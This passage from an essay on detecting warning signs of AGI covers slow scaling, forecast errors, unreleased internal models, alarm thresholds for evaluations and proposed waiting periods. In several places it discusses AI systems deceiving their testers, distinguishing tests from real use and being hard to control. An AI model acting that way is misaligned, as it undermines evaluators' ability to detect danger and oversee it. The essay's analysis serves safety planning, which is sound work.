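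A critic asked what would happen if developers increased a system's computing power and access very slowly. A system just below human level would then become slightly superhuman after a small increase, and people could recognise it at that point. The number of chances to test the system depends on the size of each increase. Suppose a weak general system becomes dangerous once it has 100 times its present computing power. Developers who double the power each time can test the system after six increases before it reaches that point. Those who increase it tenfold can test it after one, and those who go straight to a hundredfold have no chance to test it before it becomes dangerous.

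Ruthenis agreed that slow scaling could work in principle but raised several difficulties. An AI with the abilities of a human genius might already be able to cause a catastrophe, so developers would have to catch it at an ordinary human level or below, where it is hardest to recognise. A slightly superhuman system would probably also be good at deceiving its testers. Ruthenis therefore thought only tools for inspecting a system's internal workings could give reliable warning.

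The critic also proposed a behavioural test, reasoning that if people's ability to do science shows that they are general, science should reveal a general AI too. Developers could remove everything about one field from a model's training data, such as complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are for computers. They could then give the model the problems that led people to create the field and see whether it reinvents the field. Starting with small fields would partly answer Ruthenis's worry that only a genius could pass a test of original discovery. But training a large model this way would be expensive, and removing every trace of the field's ideas would be hard.

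There may also be more time than Ruthenis expected. Another reader pointed out that some programming languages are Turing-complete but so awkward that hardly anyone wants to use them. A new general mind might similarly need a long time to build useful concepts, just as people need years of education before they can design an aircraft.

Inspecting a model's internal workings cannot yet provide the warning that Ruthenis wants. Barez and colleagues write that methods for explaining what happens inside models have lagged behind the models' abilities. Researchers could follow the hidden growth of a method for clock arithmetic because they had first worked out what the finished method looked like, but nobody has a finished general intelligence to compare with.

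Slow scaling is therefore the more promising answer, but only if developers choose small steps. Mythos Preview was reportedly about five times the size of its predecessors.

### Signs that people missed

A surprise can have two quite different causes. Either nothing observable changed beforehand, or something did and people overlooked or misread it.

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay gave an example of the first kind. Somebody rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the one that succeeds, the correct forecast is that it will take twenty more rolls on average. If AGI needed one lucky insight with a 5% chance of arriving each year, the best forecast would stay at twenty years until the insight arrived, however closely people watched.

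AI progress over the last two years has surprised people in the second way. Todd compared forecasts with results over 18 months and found that most had been too low:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
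| Time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most, as did the general public. AI experts did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd estimates that anyone who read their six-month predictions as six to 18 months would have done well. This fits Yudkowsky's point that the best-informed people see furthest ahead, although the company leaders also had products to sell.

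One of the main reasons Todd gives for his errors is that nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old and new rates. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 6 points a year on the old trend and 14 on the new one. Over 18 months, someone using the old rate would expect a rise of 9 points and see 21. The 12-point gap equals about ten months of progress at the new rate, and even a halfway forecast would be about five months behind. By contrast, every record-setting model in Epoch AI's analysis of that trend was less than two months away from the line.

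His other mistake was not fully appreciating that going from 2% to 4% on a test can be about as large a step in ability as going from 10% to 20%. On a test with a steepness of 0.2 on Epoch AI's scale, the first step requires 3.6 points of ability and the second requires 4.1, while going from 10% to 12% requires only one point. Someone who counts percentage points will see scores rise slowly for a long time and then seem to speed up suddenly.

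Surprise is therefore poor evidence of a discontinuity. Warning signs were visible in these cases, and Todd's forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025. The mathematical results are a partial exception. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, because he expected a larger gap between hard exercises with known answers and original discoveries. No trend line measured that gap, so better arithmetic would not have been enough to predict the result.

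### What outsiders cannot see

Some warning signs are visible only inside companies. More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and very hard to control in tests. An unreleased version of Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. The public learned what these models could do from those results but could not test the models.

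Employees are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a company's best model improves at a constant rate, and its public models stay four months behind until the company stops releasing models for a year. When it then releases its best model, outsiders see 16 months of progress in one day. AI Impacts' formula subtracts the 12 months that have passed, so the public record shows a four-month discontinuity even though progress inside the company was steady.

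In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", an unreleased model that its staff used heavily for programming and generating data. The company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 improved on Mythos 5 by less than Mythos had improved on Opus 4.6, so anyone who knew about it would have had an extra data point on the trend.

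Mills also reports that recent breakthroughs shocked the companies' own researchers. Their surprise is better evidence of a real jump than the public's, because they had seen the intermediate models. But Mills's sources are anonymous, the article gives no measurements, and Todd's results show that a steady trend can surprise experts.

Even evaluators with access to the strongest models could miss warning signs. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes test results less informative.

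### How early an alarm has to sound

Testers can allow for delays and jumps by setting the alarm well below the level of ability they consider dangerous. Suppose they test the strongest model every three months, companies and governments need six months to respond, and a new model may be seven months ahead of the trend, as Mythos Preview was in hacking.

In the worst case, today's model scores just below the alarm level. Before the next test, ordinary progress adds three months and a jump adds seven, so the testers find a model that is ten months above the alarm level. Progress continues for the six months of the response. The alarm level therefore has to be 16 months of ordinary progress below the danger level:

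safety margin = time between tests + time to respond + largest expected jump

Epoch AI's index rises by 14 points a year, or about 19 points in 16 months. If danger began at 190, a figure chosen only for illustration, a warning 16 months ahead would have to come at 171. Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 174, would already have triggered it.

The margin changes with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Margin in months of ordinary progress |
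|---|---|
| As above | 16 |
| Testers run the tests every month | 14 |
| Developers stop improving the model while they respond | 10 |
| Testers see only public models, which are four months behind | 20 |
| Progress doubles in speed after the last test | 25 |

Stopping development during the response helps the most. Feedback makes the safety margin harder to set. In the last row, nine months of testing and responding use up 18 months of ordinary progress and the jump adds seven more, for a total of 25 months, so a 16-month margin would be too small.

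With a wide margin, the alarm may sound more than a year before the danger, while the system still looks harmless, and people who have seen several such alarms may stop responding. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may lock in measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people unprotected.

The calculation fails under the new-paradigm hypothesis because it depends on the dangerous system climbing the same scale as its predecessors, at a rate testers already know. An early brain-like system of the kind Byrnes describes would score far below language models on every test of useful work. Testers would have no past trend for it, so they could not say how many points correspond to a month of progress or how large a jump to expect. If they set the alarm threshold low enough to catch it, hundreds of harmless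 research projects would set it off too. If they tracked only the highest score in the world, they would be measuring language models until the new system overtook them. Tests of how quickly a small system learns from little data might work better, but someone would first have to decide that an obscure project was worth testing.

### What companies and governments do now

Current policy relies mainly on capability thresholds. A company describes in advance what a dangerous ability would look like, tests its models for it, and promises certain safeguards if it appears. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Most of these commitments are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of these practices into law.

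OpenAI's Astra model was a real test of the system. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company slowed the model's release in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity risks. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that at the start of September, OpenAI said Astra had reached the "critical" level and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest cybersecurity abilities. The threshold worked in the sense that OpenAI found the danger before the public had the model, but the company had already built it. A threshold of this kind controls what happens to a dangerous system after it is built, so it cannot serve as a warning that one is coming.

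It may also do little about use inside the company. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company's responsibility begins during training.

Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers that would come earlier. For example, they say planners should reconsider their assumptions once AI can complete several-week software projects without help, or once it has substantially automated more than half of AI research. The first trigger is close, since recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If the length of those tasks keeps doubling at the current rate, it would reach two weeks in about four months.

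The International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, warns that progress until 2030 is hard to predict and could slow, continue or accelerate dramatically. It described AI agents that could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour. By April, according to Todd's figures, the length of task that agents could complete with 80% success had reached three hours. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but the gap supports Sarma and colleagues' view that yearly assessments are too slow. They want continuous monitoring of many indicators to detect abrupt changes as well as trends.

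*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. This would give testers time to discover a jump in capabilities before the model helped to build its successor. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version as an experiment.

The wait would slow progress only modestly. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in a takeoff model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays are this short because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly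 inadequate and compares it to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving near a canyon in thick fog. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the plan a step in the right direction but thinks that many years of slowdown and an agreement with China would be needed to make the risk very small. Amodei considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

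The wait is more useful as a source of warning than these delays suggest. Two or three months is long enough for a round of tests, which would take place before the new model could speed up research. But the wait would still be much shorter than the six months allowed for a response in the example above. It also applies only to frontier models, so it would not cover an obscure system of a new kind until that system was already among the strongest in the world.
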